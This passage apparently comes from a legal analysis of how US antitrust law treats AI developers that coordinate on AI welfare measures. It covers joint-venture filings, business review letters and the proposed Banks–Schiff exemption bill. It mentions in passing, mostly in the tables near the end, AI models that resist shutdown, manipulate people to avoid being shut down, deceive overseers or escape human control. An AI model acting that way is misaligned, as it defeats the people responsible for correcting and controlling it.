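Excluded conduct is not necessarily illegal. The ordinary tests and treble damages apply to it, as they would if the NCRPA did not exist.

To get the lower damages, a member of the venture must notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The notice names the members and describes the venture's nature and objectives. The agencies have 30 days to publish a summary in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and they keep the rest confidential. Members must report any change in membership within 90 days.

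The limit applies only to lawsuits that begin after the notice takes effect, either on publication or, if the agencies miss their deadline, 30 days after filing. Suppose the developers sign on March 1. If they wait until May 30, the last day allowed, to file the notice, a subscriber who sues in mid-June may still be able to claim treble damages. If they file it on March 2, they have the protection by the beginning of April.

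Filing a notice does not give the venture the agencies' approval. Either agency or a private plaintiff can still sue to stop it.

### Standards bodies and the companies that take part

In 2004 Congress extended the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) to standards bodies. A body qualifies if its procedures provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. It must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of starting work on a standard.

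The extension does not protect the companies that take part, because Congress excluded "the parties participating" in a standards body from the definition of one. The limit on damages also does not cover anyone who works directly on the standard, is not a full-time employee of the body, and is in a business likely to benefit directly from the work. The four developers would fit that description, and so would the engineers they sent to meetings. Congress also added a note, which PocketLaw reproduces, that leaves the companies' conduct under "the existing standard" of review, whatever test applies to the body.

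If a standard unreasonably cost customers $100 million, the body would owe up to $100 million and the developers up to $300 million. A nonprofit probably could not pay even $100 million, so the plaintiff would pursue the developers. In *Hydrolevel*, the boiler code case, the engineers' society might have owed only single damages if the extension had existed and the society had filed, because interpreting a standard is a covered activity. The rival manufacturer whose vice president helped draft the letter would have gained nothing from the filing.

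Developers that want protection for themselves should therefore do the research through a joint venture and file in their own names. The standards body can then turn the results into a standard and make its own filing. If the developers do the research inside the standards body instead, they risk losing that protection.

A standards body that adopted the cap might still claim rule of reason treatment, because the exclusions for such bodies list price agreements and market division but not limits on output. A plaintiff would answer that a cap restrains prices by reducing supply, and that a limit on how much companies sell is not a technical standard. Even if the body's argument succeeded, the signatories could not use it.

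### What the cap could cost

As a quick estimate, the exposure from clause 6 is $600 million a year, or $1.8 billion when trebled, if all 50 million subscribers pay the $1 monthly overcharge. This is an upper limit because the cap leaves only 45 million subscribers in the market, and 10 million of those buy from firms outside the code and may have no right to sue.

The last column shows what the signatories would owe if the NCRPA covered the clause and they had filed. It includes interest, which under the NCRPA normally runs from the date the injury began. The figures assume a rate of 4% and a judgment three years after that date.

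| Subscribers counted | One year's overcharge | Trebled | Single damages with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million who stay with the signatories | $420 million | $1.26 billion | $472 million |
| 45 million who stay in the market | $540 million | $1.62 billion | $607 million |
| All 50 million | $600 million | $1.8 billion | $675 million |

The NCRPA does not cover the cap, so a filing would not bring the signatories any of the estimated saving, which is more than $1.1 billion on the highest estimate. Describing the cap as part of their research laboratory would not change this, because the Act limits damages only for conduct that belongs to a joint venture as Congress defined it.

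Joint liability increases each company's exposure, because a plaintiff can collect the whole judgment from a single signatory. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), a case about an alleged concrete cartel, the Supreme Court held that a defendant who pays cannot recover a share from the others.

Settlements increase the pressure because courts subtract them after trebling the loss, so a company that refuses to settle can owe far more than its share. If three signatories each settle for $100 million and the fourth loses at trial, the fourth owes three times the $600 million loss, minus the $300 million already paid, or $1.5 billion. Its extra profit from the cap was $30 million a year, so it would need 50 years to earn that sum. With single damages it would owe $300 million, before interest.

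Companies can agree in advance how to divide a judgment, as the egg producers did. The agreement helps a company only if the others can pay their shares.

### Asking the enforcers first

Developers can also ask the U.S. Department of Justice to review proposed conduct before they act. Under its *Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure*, the Department states its enforcement intentions in a business review letter, but it has no authority to give private parties advisory opinions.

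The program was inactive from 2021 until July 8, 2026, when Deputy Assistant Attorney General Dina Kallay announced its return, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice* (2026). The Department had issued more than 150 letters in the preceding 30 years, usually within three to six months of a request. The law firm warns that staff shortages may now make the wait longer. No letter under the revived program seems to have appeared by early December.

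The request must describe the conduct, identify the parties and explain their competitive importance in each market. It must also include "all relevant data", and the Department can ask for more. For a welfare label, the developers would need to submit the full text, their market shares, the test and the evidence behind it, the rules on who may use the label, and any estimate of the label's effect on prices. They should ask before they sign, because the Department reviews only proposed conduct.

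In a favorable letter, the Department usually states that it has "no present intention" to challenge the plan. In 2020 it reviewed a platform that licensed many companies' 5G patents together and found it unlikely to harm competition. ICLE notes that an important safeguard was that each patent owner could still license its patents separately. A welfare label would have a similar safeguard if every signatory remained free to sell unlabelled services.

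The FTC's equivalent is an advisory opinion. Under FTC rules, the full Commission may issue one if a proposed action raises a substantial or novel question without clear precedent, or if the subject is of significant public interest. FTC staff can answer other requests, but their advice does not bind the Commission. The Commission can withdraw its own opinion, but it will not proceed against a company for relying on that opinion in good faith if the company disclosed all the relevant facts and stops promptly when told to.

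The FTC ordinarily declines a request for an advisory opinion if answering it would require extensive investigation or testing. Developers should therefore not make their request depend on whether models can suffer. They could instead ask whether a label that accurately reports a published test would restrict competition.

Each document states only what one agency thinks or intends to do, so neither binds a court or stops customers and state attorneys general from suing. A favorable letter might persuade a judge that the arrangement is reasonable, but it would not reduce treble damages to single damages. Plaintiffs could use an unfavorable letter as an outline for a complaint.

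The Department could also reconsider its position if the facts change, for example if the developers replace the welfare test six months after getting a letter. The developers could reduce this risk by asking the Department to review the procedure for changing tests as well as the first test.

Officials have so far given mixed signals about AI cooperation. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported in September that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they could agree to limit AI development. Another top US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Officials would probably be more receptive to a narrow request about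 welfare research than to one about limits on models.

### Agreements the government sponsors

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilizing industry in emergencies, offers much stronger protection. Companies that follow a voluntary agreement under this section have a defense against civil and criminal antitrust cases, including private suits and cases under state law. They have to prove they acted within the agreement, and they lose the defense if they acted in order to violate antitrust law.

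The companies cannot create such an agreement themselves. The President, or an official with delegated power, must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. The government then consults the industry and supervises the drafting. Before the agreement takes effect, the Attorney General must find in writing that the same purpose could not reasonably be achieved through a less anticompetitive agreement or without any agreement. The agreement lasts up to five years, and the government can renew it.

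During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to coordinate companies that made and distributed medical supplies. In the statute, "national defense" covers homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as military production.

AI welfare on its own almost certainly doesn't qualify, because harm to a model is not a threat to any of these. Developers might have a case if they could show that models in distress behave unpredictably and that some of these models help run power grids or military systems. But the agreement would then exist to protect those systems, and the Attorney General would ask why the companies could not keep unreliable models out of them. A halt on releasing consumer chatbots would be hard to justify on that basis. The Trump administration also seems unlikely to sponsor an agreement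 on welfare after its scornful response to the companies' request for a safety exemption.

### The withdrawn guidelines

Companies could also once compare a planned agreement with the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000 and withdrew on December 11, 2024. According to ITIF, the agencies gave four reasons for the withdrawal: the guidelines did not reflect later court decisions, relied partly on withdrawn policy statements, used outdated methods of analysis, and did not address developments such as AI. American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* (2026) recounts that the agencies offered no replacement and referred companies to statutes and court decisions. FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissented, warning that the withdrawal would leave businesses "grasping in the dark".

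The four signatories lost less than smaller companies did when the old safe harbor ended. It covered collaborations whose members together had at most 20% of each affected market. If the signatories are equal in size, each has 20%, so any two of them would exceed the limit. The safe harbor also excluded agreements that were illegal per se, so it probably would not have covered the cap, whatever the signatories' size.

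A separate rule for research might have helped developers more. It presumed a joint research venture lawful if at least three independent efforts had the assets and the incentive to do closely similar research. It is unclear whether a shared welfare laboratory would have met this condition. Eleos and the Center for AI Safety study AI welfare, but neither trains leading models, so an enforcer might not have counted their work as closely similar.

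On February 23, 2026, the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into possible new guidance. The FTC asked which topics and technologies needed attention, and what legal or economic developments the agencies should consider.

Many of the replies dealt with AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for guidance on AI safety and security. A computer industry association wanted an explicit safe harbor for innovation markets, including AI, according to MLex's *DOJ, FTC should place safe harbors in US collaboration guidelines* (2026). ICLE proposed restoring the 20% limit and adding a 25% limit for research, with two years' grace for ventures whose success takes them over the limit. It also wanted the agencies to confirm that the rule of reason applies to safety standards open to everyone on equal terms.

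Neither limit would help the four signatories. The most relevant proposal for them comes from Abbott (2026), a former FTC general counsel. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott wanted the agencies to say that they ordinarily will not challenge research limited to testing and early development, or standards with objective technical and safety goals. Welfare tests would fit the first category more easily than the second, since there is no agreed objective measure of AI welfare. Abbott would not protect naked agreements on price or output, so the cap would still be open to challenge.

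The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, when experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked for the return of safe harbors. As of early December, the agencies had published neither a draft nor a final version.

*AI & Antitrust* (2026), a later survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow the release of AI capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help, and some suggested business review letters. One objected to any guidance that weighed safety against lost competition, because *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids that balancing and because other social goals would soon get the same treatment. AI welfare would be such a goal, so guidelines that reassured developers about safety testing might do little for a welfare rule unless the rule also benefited customers.

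### The best protection for each clause

| Clause | Best available protection | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Common assessment method | NCRPA filing for a joint laboratory | Single damages, if a court finds the venture unreasonable |
| 2. Exchange of results | The same filing, limited to research data | Any exchange of launch dates, capacity or costs |
| 3. Storing weights | Probably none needed, though a shared research archive could join the filing | Very little |
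| 4. Leaving abusive conversations | Business review letter, plus the standards body's own filing | Treble damages for the developers |
| 5. No acted distress | Business review letter or FTC opinion on a notice instead of a ban | Private and state lawsuits |
| 6. Cap on running models | None | Treble damages, joint liability and possible criminal charges |
| 7. Halt on releases | None, unless the government sponsors an agreement under section 708 | The same as for clause 6 |
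| 8. Refusal to deal | None | Treble damages, including the lost profits of excluded firms |

The developers can obtain these protections in stages. They could sign a research agreement with only clauses 1 and 2, file the notice the next day and begin testing. They could also ask the Justice Department about a common rule for clause 4 and a notice for clause 5, and sign neither until it answered. If the answer took six months, each developer could still adopt its own version in the meantime, as Anthropic did when it let Claude end conversations.

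## Asking for a new safe harbor or exemption

Existing US law gives the cap on running models and the release halt almost no protection. Congress could change that by passing an exemption, a statute that puts certain agreements outside antitrust law. Enforcers could offer a safe harbor, which is weaker, by stating the conditions under which they will not challenge an agreement. In 2026 politicians, lawyers and think tanks proposed both for AI safety. Their proposals were aimed at weapons, theft and loss of control, so developers who want protection for a welfare standard would probably need a separate exemption or safe harbor.

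### The Banks–Schiff bill

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced on July 23. It would let competitors give each other information or assistance, including software, data and staff, to deal with an AI security risk. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the release, use, development or training of AI in order to reduce such a risk. The bill covers six risks:

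- A hostile state (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran) steals, copies or weaponizes a model in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- A model substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health.
- People lose much of their ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system.
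- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes.
- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model, either for one of the four states or in a way that creates a substantial risk of the outcomes above.

A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. Under the bill's definition of that phrase, no more than an insubstantial part of the action may serve other purposes. Companies that receive information would also need internal controls that limit its use for anything else.

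Before starting a joint delay, the companies would have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division written notice of the risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need approval or have to wait for a reply. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay and no expiry date for the exemption. The Department would have to keep the notice secret and could use it only to seek an injunction, so subscribers might never learn that the companies had agreed to hold back a model.

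The Department could still ask a court to stop the companies if they failed to prove their purpose, or if the Department showed that their agreement was likely to increase AI security risks overall. The bill does not clearly require the companies to prove that a delay would work.

The bill also differs from its sponsors' description of it. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, lists price fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization as conduct that stays illegal. In the U.S. Senate text, that list limits only the exchange of information and assistance, not agreements on delays. Price fixing would probably fail the exclusive-purpose test anyway, and courts usually read antitrust exemptions narrowly. It is less clear that a boycott would fail, because refusing to supply a model to a careless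 firm is one way of limiting the model's deployment.

Nine representatives, six Republicans and three Democrats, sponsored the same bill in the House. It went to the Judiciary Committee (U.S. House of Representatives, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026), and FastDemocracy listed no further action as of late August (*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). Both versions will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

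### The defense bill and other designs

In June, Representative Bob Latta, the bill's main House sponsor, had offered an earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), apparently meant for the annual defense bill. It gave enforcers more power. Companies had to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department, and they lost the exemption if either agency determined that they were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The July bill gives the FTC no role and leaves those judgments to a court.

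*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year. The exemption does not seem to have survived later negotiations.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* supports the Banks–Schiff bill and recommends that the agencies issue a statement as a first step. Its writers had drafted their own proposal in 2025 through the Law Reform Institute, which then advised the bill's sponsors.

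Felstead would amend the NCRPA, the law on joint research ventures, to cover output restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk. Developers could use it only after a specific trigger, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, and only through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. These conditions are stricter than those in the Banks–Schiff bill, which would allow a secret delay of any length.

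The amendment would also protect developers less than it appears to. Judges would apply the rule of reason, but under *Professional Engineers* they still could not count a safety benefit that comes from reducing competition. Unless Congress also told judges to count that benefit, developers might still lose and pay single instead of treble damages.

| Proposal | What developers could do together | Oversight | Expiry | Status in early December 2026 |
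|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks–Schiff bill | Share information and delay or limit AI | Notice to the Justice Department, which can seek an injunction | None | Apparently still in committee |
| Latta's June amendment | Much the same | Notice to the Justice Department and the FTC, either of which can end the protection | None | Superseded by the July bill |
| Felstead's NCRPA amendment | Limit output after a specific safety trigger | A public, reviewable process | A time limit on each restriction | No bill |
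| Felstead's information exemption | Share research on the risks of advanced models | Modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity law | Not specified | Banks–Schiff takes a similar approach |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute's safe harbor | Work together on AI safety and cybersecurity | The Justice Department and the FTC, through new guidelines | The agencies could withdraw it at any time | No guidelines yet |

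### Do company lawyers block cooperation?

Supporters of a safe harbor or exemption argue that antitrust law prevents cooperation the government should want. Their main example is cooperation against distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff reports that Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. A developer can make copying harder by first releasing a model only to trusted partners, but the copiers can turn to a rival's model of similar quality. Developers would therefore have to restrict early access together, and a court might treat that as an output restriction.

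Just Security applies the same reasoning to government testing. An executive order asks developers to give the government 30 days with a new model before release. If only one company offered 90 days, it would fall behind its competitors.

The best evidence that lawyers discourage cooperation between developers is congressional testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. He said antitrust law had made the Forum's members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Just Security says that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often blame in-house lawyers. It also quotes a 2024 prediction by the Institute for Law & AI that "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would be unlikely to allow much contact between ordinary employees of rival companies.

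This evidence suggests only that lawyers slow cooperation and narrow its subjects. They have not stopped it, since three of the Forum's members were already sharing information about distillation when Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) appeared in April. Outsiders cannot check off-the-record remarks, and most of the people quoted would benefit from an exemption or want one. Companies may also find it convenient to blame the law when they would rather not talk to each other. Just Security accepts that competition and personal rivalries also hinder cooperation.

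Still, the risk that the lawyers see is real. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division was asked in April about the companies' work on distillation and replied that it was "certainly something that we monitor", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*. Joint delays are even riskier because competitors who agree to hold back products may face the per se rule, so a lawyer who refuses to approve one is giving sound advice.

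There seem to be no reports of lawyers blocking a joint welfare project, so developers who asked Congress for a welfare exemption could cite only a general fear of antitrust liability. They could build a better case by proposing a specific shared test, asking the Justice Department to review it, and publishing the outcome.

### The opposition

The idea became a political dispute in September, after Amodei asked for a waiver in his essay. Three days later, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and exemptions. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic directly. The suspicion is that large companies would help write rules that newcomers struggle to meet, then agree among themselves to compete less.

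The companies had given Ferguson some grounds for this. Writing on OpenAI's behalf on September 9, Lehane (2026) had called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Law360 reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this request "moat-digging".

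The objection is weaker against sharing information about a stolen model, because such sharing does not obviously keep anyone out of the market. Small developers could also use the Banks–Schiff exemption, and they may need it more than the members of the Frontier Model Forum. Ferguson also seems more open to guidance than to an exemption. Felstead points out that Ferguson, as an FTC commissioner in 2024, voted against withdrawing the old guidelines on collaboration.

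*Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) reported that two Republican senators also criticized the idea of an exemption on the day Ferguson spoke. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, was pressing for regulation. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill.

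Critics of corporate power reached a similar position. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in the Washington Monthly, called the industry's request a "ruse" and proposed a structure for safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). She wanted Congress to help regulate AI.

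The antitrust experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel in November were less hostile, but most preferred agency guidance to an exemption. One warned that industries have a long record of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a standards body could deal with safety problems under existing law. A third preferred direct regulation because developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public. At least one was willing to consider an exemption, worrying that coordination without defined limits would become a "slippery slope".

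The Chamber published the comments without names or a count, so they are more useful for their reasoning than as a poll. It also asked only about slowing or coordinating the rollout of new capabilities, so the answers are little help in judging whether the experts would protect an exchange of test results.

One respondent preferred guidance because agencies can change or withdraw it more easily than Congress can amend a statute. That is an advantage for AI welfare, where a test that looks sound now may be discredited within a year. But private plaintiffs could still sue developers who followed the guidance.

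Most of these objections would apply more strongly to a welfare exemption. Ferguson distrusts companies that say they are protecting the public, and a company asking permission to sell less in order to protect its own software would meet at least as much distrust.

### What industries did with earlier exemptions

Congress has occasionally let competitors cooperate for a social aim. The closest precedent for a welfare code is the Television Program Improvement Act of 1990. American broadcasters had a voluntary code, but the Justice Department sued in 1979 over its limits on advertising, and the broadcasters abandoned it after losing part of the case. Networks later cited antitrust law as a reason not to discuss television violence with one another.

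The 1990 Act let the television industry agree on voluntary guidelines to reduce the harm from violent programs. The exemption did not protect boycotts, and it expired after three years, in December 1993. ABC, CBS and NBC took two of those years to publish joint standards, which left each network to judge its own programs. In mid-1993 they also agreed to show warnings before some violent programs. In 1996 Congress required most new television sets to contain a V-chip, which lets parents block programs according to their rating.

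The networks were allowed to cooperate but still wanted viewers, which may explain why they chose mild rules. AI developers would have a similar reason to agree on storing weights and to avoid any rule that would drive customers away.

Universities had a worse experience with their exemption. After the Justice Department's case against MIT and the Ivy League, Congress allowed universities to use common principles for calculating financial aid, provided they admitted every student without regard to ability to pay. In January 2022, former students sued a group of leading universities, alleging that some had favored applicants from wealthy families and so had never met the condition. The exemption expired that September and the group disbanded. By early 2024, ten universities had agreed to pay $284 million in total, without admitting wrongdoing.

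Developers should expect similar lawsuits over the "exclusive purpose" condition in the Banks–Schiff bill. A plaintiff could wait until a joint delay ended, obtain the companies' emails, and argue that profit was a substantial part of its purpose. If the argument succeeded, the companies would owe treble damages for conduct they believed was exempt.

The Banks–Schiff bill follows the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Companies had hesitated to tell competitors about attacks on their networks, and the enforcers' 2014 policy statement could not protect them from private lawsuits. Congress therefore allowed companies to exchange information about cyber threats and help one another for cybersecurity purposes. Just Security concedes that the law may not have changed much of what was legal, but says it made companies far more certain about what they were allowed to do.

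The 2015 law does not permit competitors to exchange customer lists or information about future competitive plans. The Banks–Schiff bill copies most of that law's prohibitions but omits those two. The omission has a practical purpose, since developers cannot coordinate a release without discussing when they plan to release. But it also removes a safeguard against the exchanges most useful to a cartel.

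A coalition of financial, energy and technology groups called the 2015 law "instrumental" to their collective defense, according to SIFMA's *America's Critical Infrastructure Sectors Urge Congress to Reauthorize Cybersecurity Information-Sharing Law*. But the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022.

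The law was due to expire on September 30, 2025, and Congress missed the deadline during a government shutdown. Companies kept their protection for information they had already shared, but for about six weeks they could not count on it for anything new they shared. Congress revived the law in November, at first only until January 30, 2026.

A gap like this would do little harm to a shared welfare test, since developers could keep using a method they had already published. It would be much more serious for a continuing agreement such as the cap. Signatories who relied on an exemption would have to abandon the cap the day the exemption expired, or risk liability for every month they continued.

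### Reading the Banks–Schiff bill against the example code

The bill does not cover the possibility of AI suffering. It might cover a security version of each clause in the example code, but it excludes the welfare versions because of their purpose.

| Clause | Would the bill cover it? | Similar conduct it might cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Common assessment method | No | Testing whether models in distress evade human control |
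| 2. Exchange of results | No | Reporting that a model resisted shutdown |
| 3. Storing weights | No | Helping one another protect stored weights from theft |
| 4. Leaving abusive conversations | No | Ending conversations about how to build a weapon |
| 5. No acted distress | Almost certainly not | Withholding models that manipulate people to avoid being shut down |
| 6. Cap on running models | No | Limiting the use of models that could help build weapons |
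| 7. Halt on releases | No | Halting models that pass an indicator of escaping control |
| 8. Refusal to deal | No | Possibly, withholding models from firms that cannot secure them |

The cap and the halt come closest to qualifying for the exemption. The U.S. Senate text allows agreements "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, deployment or use of AI, which describes both clauses well. The signatories could invoke the exemption if they adopted these clauses to prevent a biological attack, but not if they adopted them to prevent suffering.

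Developers might argue that welfare is a matter of control because a model in distress is more likely to deceive its overseers or resist shutdown. With good evidence, they could use the exemption to study that connection, but they would have to keep the project separate from their welfare work. A test designed equally to detect suffering and prevent loss of control would fail the exclusive-purpose requirement, because detecting suffering would be a substantial second purpose. A developer could also lose protection if it passed results received under the exemption to its welfare team, because it must use the information for security.

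The bill could even work against clause 3. Stored weights can be stolen, so developers could more easily use the exemption to agree to limit the use of old models than to agree to preserve them.

The other proposals are not much more promising. Felstead's suggested triggers are model vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, which do not include a model's distress. The Competitive Enterprise Institute asked for safe harbors for "AI safety and cybersecurity". An agency could define safety broadly enough to include the AI system's own safety, but nothing suggests the Institute meant this, and a developer would be unwise to rely on that reading.

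### Wording for a welfare safe harbor

A modest statute could borrow its structure from the television exemption:

> Developers do not violate the antitrust laws when they jointly develop, test and publish methods for assessing AI welfare, exchange results for models already on sale, or publish voluntary guidelines on storing retired models, ending abusive conversations and disclosing simulated distress. This section does not protect any agreement on prices, output, computing capacity or release dates, or any refusal to deal. This section expires three years after enactment.

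The statute would need to define AI welfare conditionally, so that Congress could pass the statute without deciding whether any system can fare well or badly. The definition would also let developers who share Suleyman's view write guidelines against training models to act as though they had feelings.

Protection under this wording depends on developers' conduct, whereas the Banks–Schiff bill relies heavily on their purpose. A judge can much more easily check whether an agreement limited output than whether executives cared about their models. A strict purpose test would also exclude reasonable conduct. For example, Anthropic kept an old model available partly because customers liked it, and a developer should not lose protection because a welfare measure is popular.

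The modest statute would cover clauses 1 and 3, the exchange of results for released models, and voluntary versions of clauses 4 and 5. These already carry low or moderate risk, so the statute would mainly reduce legal bills and make it easier to get a lawsuit dismissed. That may not be worth a fight in Congress, especially if the agencies' new guidelines could provide most of the same reassurance.

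To protect the cap and the halt, Congress would have to go much further and allow agreements that limit or delay AI to reduce possible harm to AI systems. Such an exemption would be easy to abuse. Suppose four developers have bought too many computers and the prices they charge customers are falling. They could commission a study, call its results worrying, and agree to run fewer models. Nobody could prove them wrong, because no accepted test of AI welfare exists. Under the assumptions used for clause 6, the developers would together earn an extra $120 million a year, and customers would lose $570 million.

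The safeguards in the Banks–Schiff bill would not work well for welfare agreements. The Justice Department can stop a security agreement by showing that it is likely to make security worse. To stop a welfare agreement, it would have to show that the cap was making models worse off, which neither it nor the developers could measure. Secrecy is also harder to justify. A public notice might help a hostile state exploit a security flaw, but subscribers could safely read about a model's signs of distress.

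Congress could strengthen the conditions by requiring an independent agency to review the evidence before a cap took effect, limiting each cap to 90 days, publishing every agreement, and making the signatories pay their extra profit into a research fund. The payment would weaken the motive for a sham agreement, but it would not compensate customers, and an agency would have to estimate what the companies would have earned without the cap.

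Under those conditions, the agency would decide whether the evidence justified a restriction, how strict the restriction should be and when it should end. The agency would be doing most of what a regulator does, but its decision would bind only the developers that chose to sign.

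## Replacing the agreement with a legal mandate

Congress or a state could go further than an exemption and pass a law that binds each developer separately. Developers that merely obey the law have not agreed on anything, so Section 1 does not apply. The law could mandate both the cap on running models and the release halt.

### Obeying the same law is not an agreement

In June 1980, voters in Berkeley, California, approved rent ceilings for about 23,000 homes. A public board could adjust the ceilings, and landlords who charged more risked fines. A group of landlords argued that the ordinance fixed prices across a whole market, which competitors cannot lawfully do by agreement. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument by eight votes to one in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986).

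The Court accepted that the ordinance would affect rents in much the same way as a "benevolent landlords' cartel", and added that such a cartel would be illegal even if the landlords had formed it out of concern for their tenants. But the city had imposed the ceilings on its own. Landlords had to obey them like any other local law, so they had made no agreement with the city or with one another.

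Felstead applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that if a statute made developers stop work when a model crossed a specified threshold, the antitrust problem "would largely fall away". In Alaga and Schuett's fourth version of coordinated pausing, the law requires such a pause. Felstead notes that the EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and reduce the risks, which raises the minimum safety standard for all those providers at once.

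A mandate also removes developers' reason for wanting an agreement, because no developer loses customers to a rival that ignores the rule. This holds as long as the regulator can enforce the rule against every firm that sells in the market, including foreign ones.

### California's cage-space law

California made cage space a legal requirement while buyers were suing egg producers for agreeing on it. In 2010 the state passed AB 1437, which banned the sale of eggs from hens kept in conditions already outlawed on California farms. In 2018, 63% of voters approved Proposition 12 (Tidgren, *California's Proposition 12 Survives Supreme Court Challenge*). It required 144 square inches for each caged hen from 2020, and from 2022 it required cage-free housing with at least the floor space set out in the 2017 edition of United Egg Producers' cage-free guidelines. California therefore enforces a space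 standard written by the trade group that egg buyers had sued, and a producer that complies with the law has not made an agreement with anyone.

Proposition 12 also bans the sale of pork from breeding pigs that cannot turn around freely, wherever the farm is. Pork producers argued that the ban unconstitutionally burdened trade between states, because farms elsewhere supply almost all of California's pork and would bear most of the cost. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of their case in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The law treated producers inside and outside California alike, and a state may generally ban the sale of goods it considers harmful to its residents' interests.

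Three of the justices wrote that no court is equipped to weigh producers' costs against the moral and health interests of Californians, and that voters and their representatives should make such choices. In an antitrust case, by contrast, a judge can count a moral interest only if it also benefits competition. California did not have to estimate how much shoppers valued a pig's comfort, as the Dutch economists did for chickens.

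A state could use *Ross* to defend a ban on selling chatbot services whose models are kept under prohibited conditions, even if the computers are in another state. But six of the nine justices thought courts could weigh a law's burdens against its benefits, and the pork producers lost partly because too few justices thought they had shown a substantial burden. A challenger with stronger evidence of cost might do better against an AI law, since many scientists would deny that the law had any benefit.

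*Ross* did not decide the status of the egg rules, because Proposition 12's restrictions on eggs and veal were not before the Court (Hogan Lovells, *US Supreme Court upholds California's Proposition 12 law regarding animal welfare*). The Justice Department later sued to overturn California's egg laws, including AB 1437, arguing that a federal egg inspection statute overrode them (National Law Review, *District Court Rules that DOJ Has No Standing*, 2026). A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the complaint in March 2026 because the government had not shown that the laws injured it (*United States v. California*, 2026). The judge did not reach the merits and allowed the government to try again. Earlier that month, another judge in the same court had dismissed a separate challenge to the pork rules (Animal Legal & Historical Center, *Triumph Foods,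 LLC v. Rob Bonta et al*, 2026).

The government alleged that California's rules had contributed to a historic rise in egg prices. Even if that is true, shoppers cannot recover treble damages from producers for obeying the rules.

Congress can still override a state's mandate. Moynihan (2026), in *'If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market'*, reported that a provision proposed for the farm bill would cancel California's pork rule. Humane World Action Fund, which campaigned against the provision, said in *Major victory for farmed animals* (2026) that lawmakers left it out of the version heading for a vote in December. The group counts this as the fifth failed attempt since 2008.

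### Asking for the law together

Antitrust law allows competitors to lobby jointly for a law. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign against the trucking industry, partly through groups that only appeared independent. They helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid joint attempts to influence legislation or its enforcement, even if the aim is to destroy a competitor.

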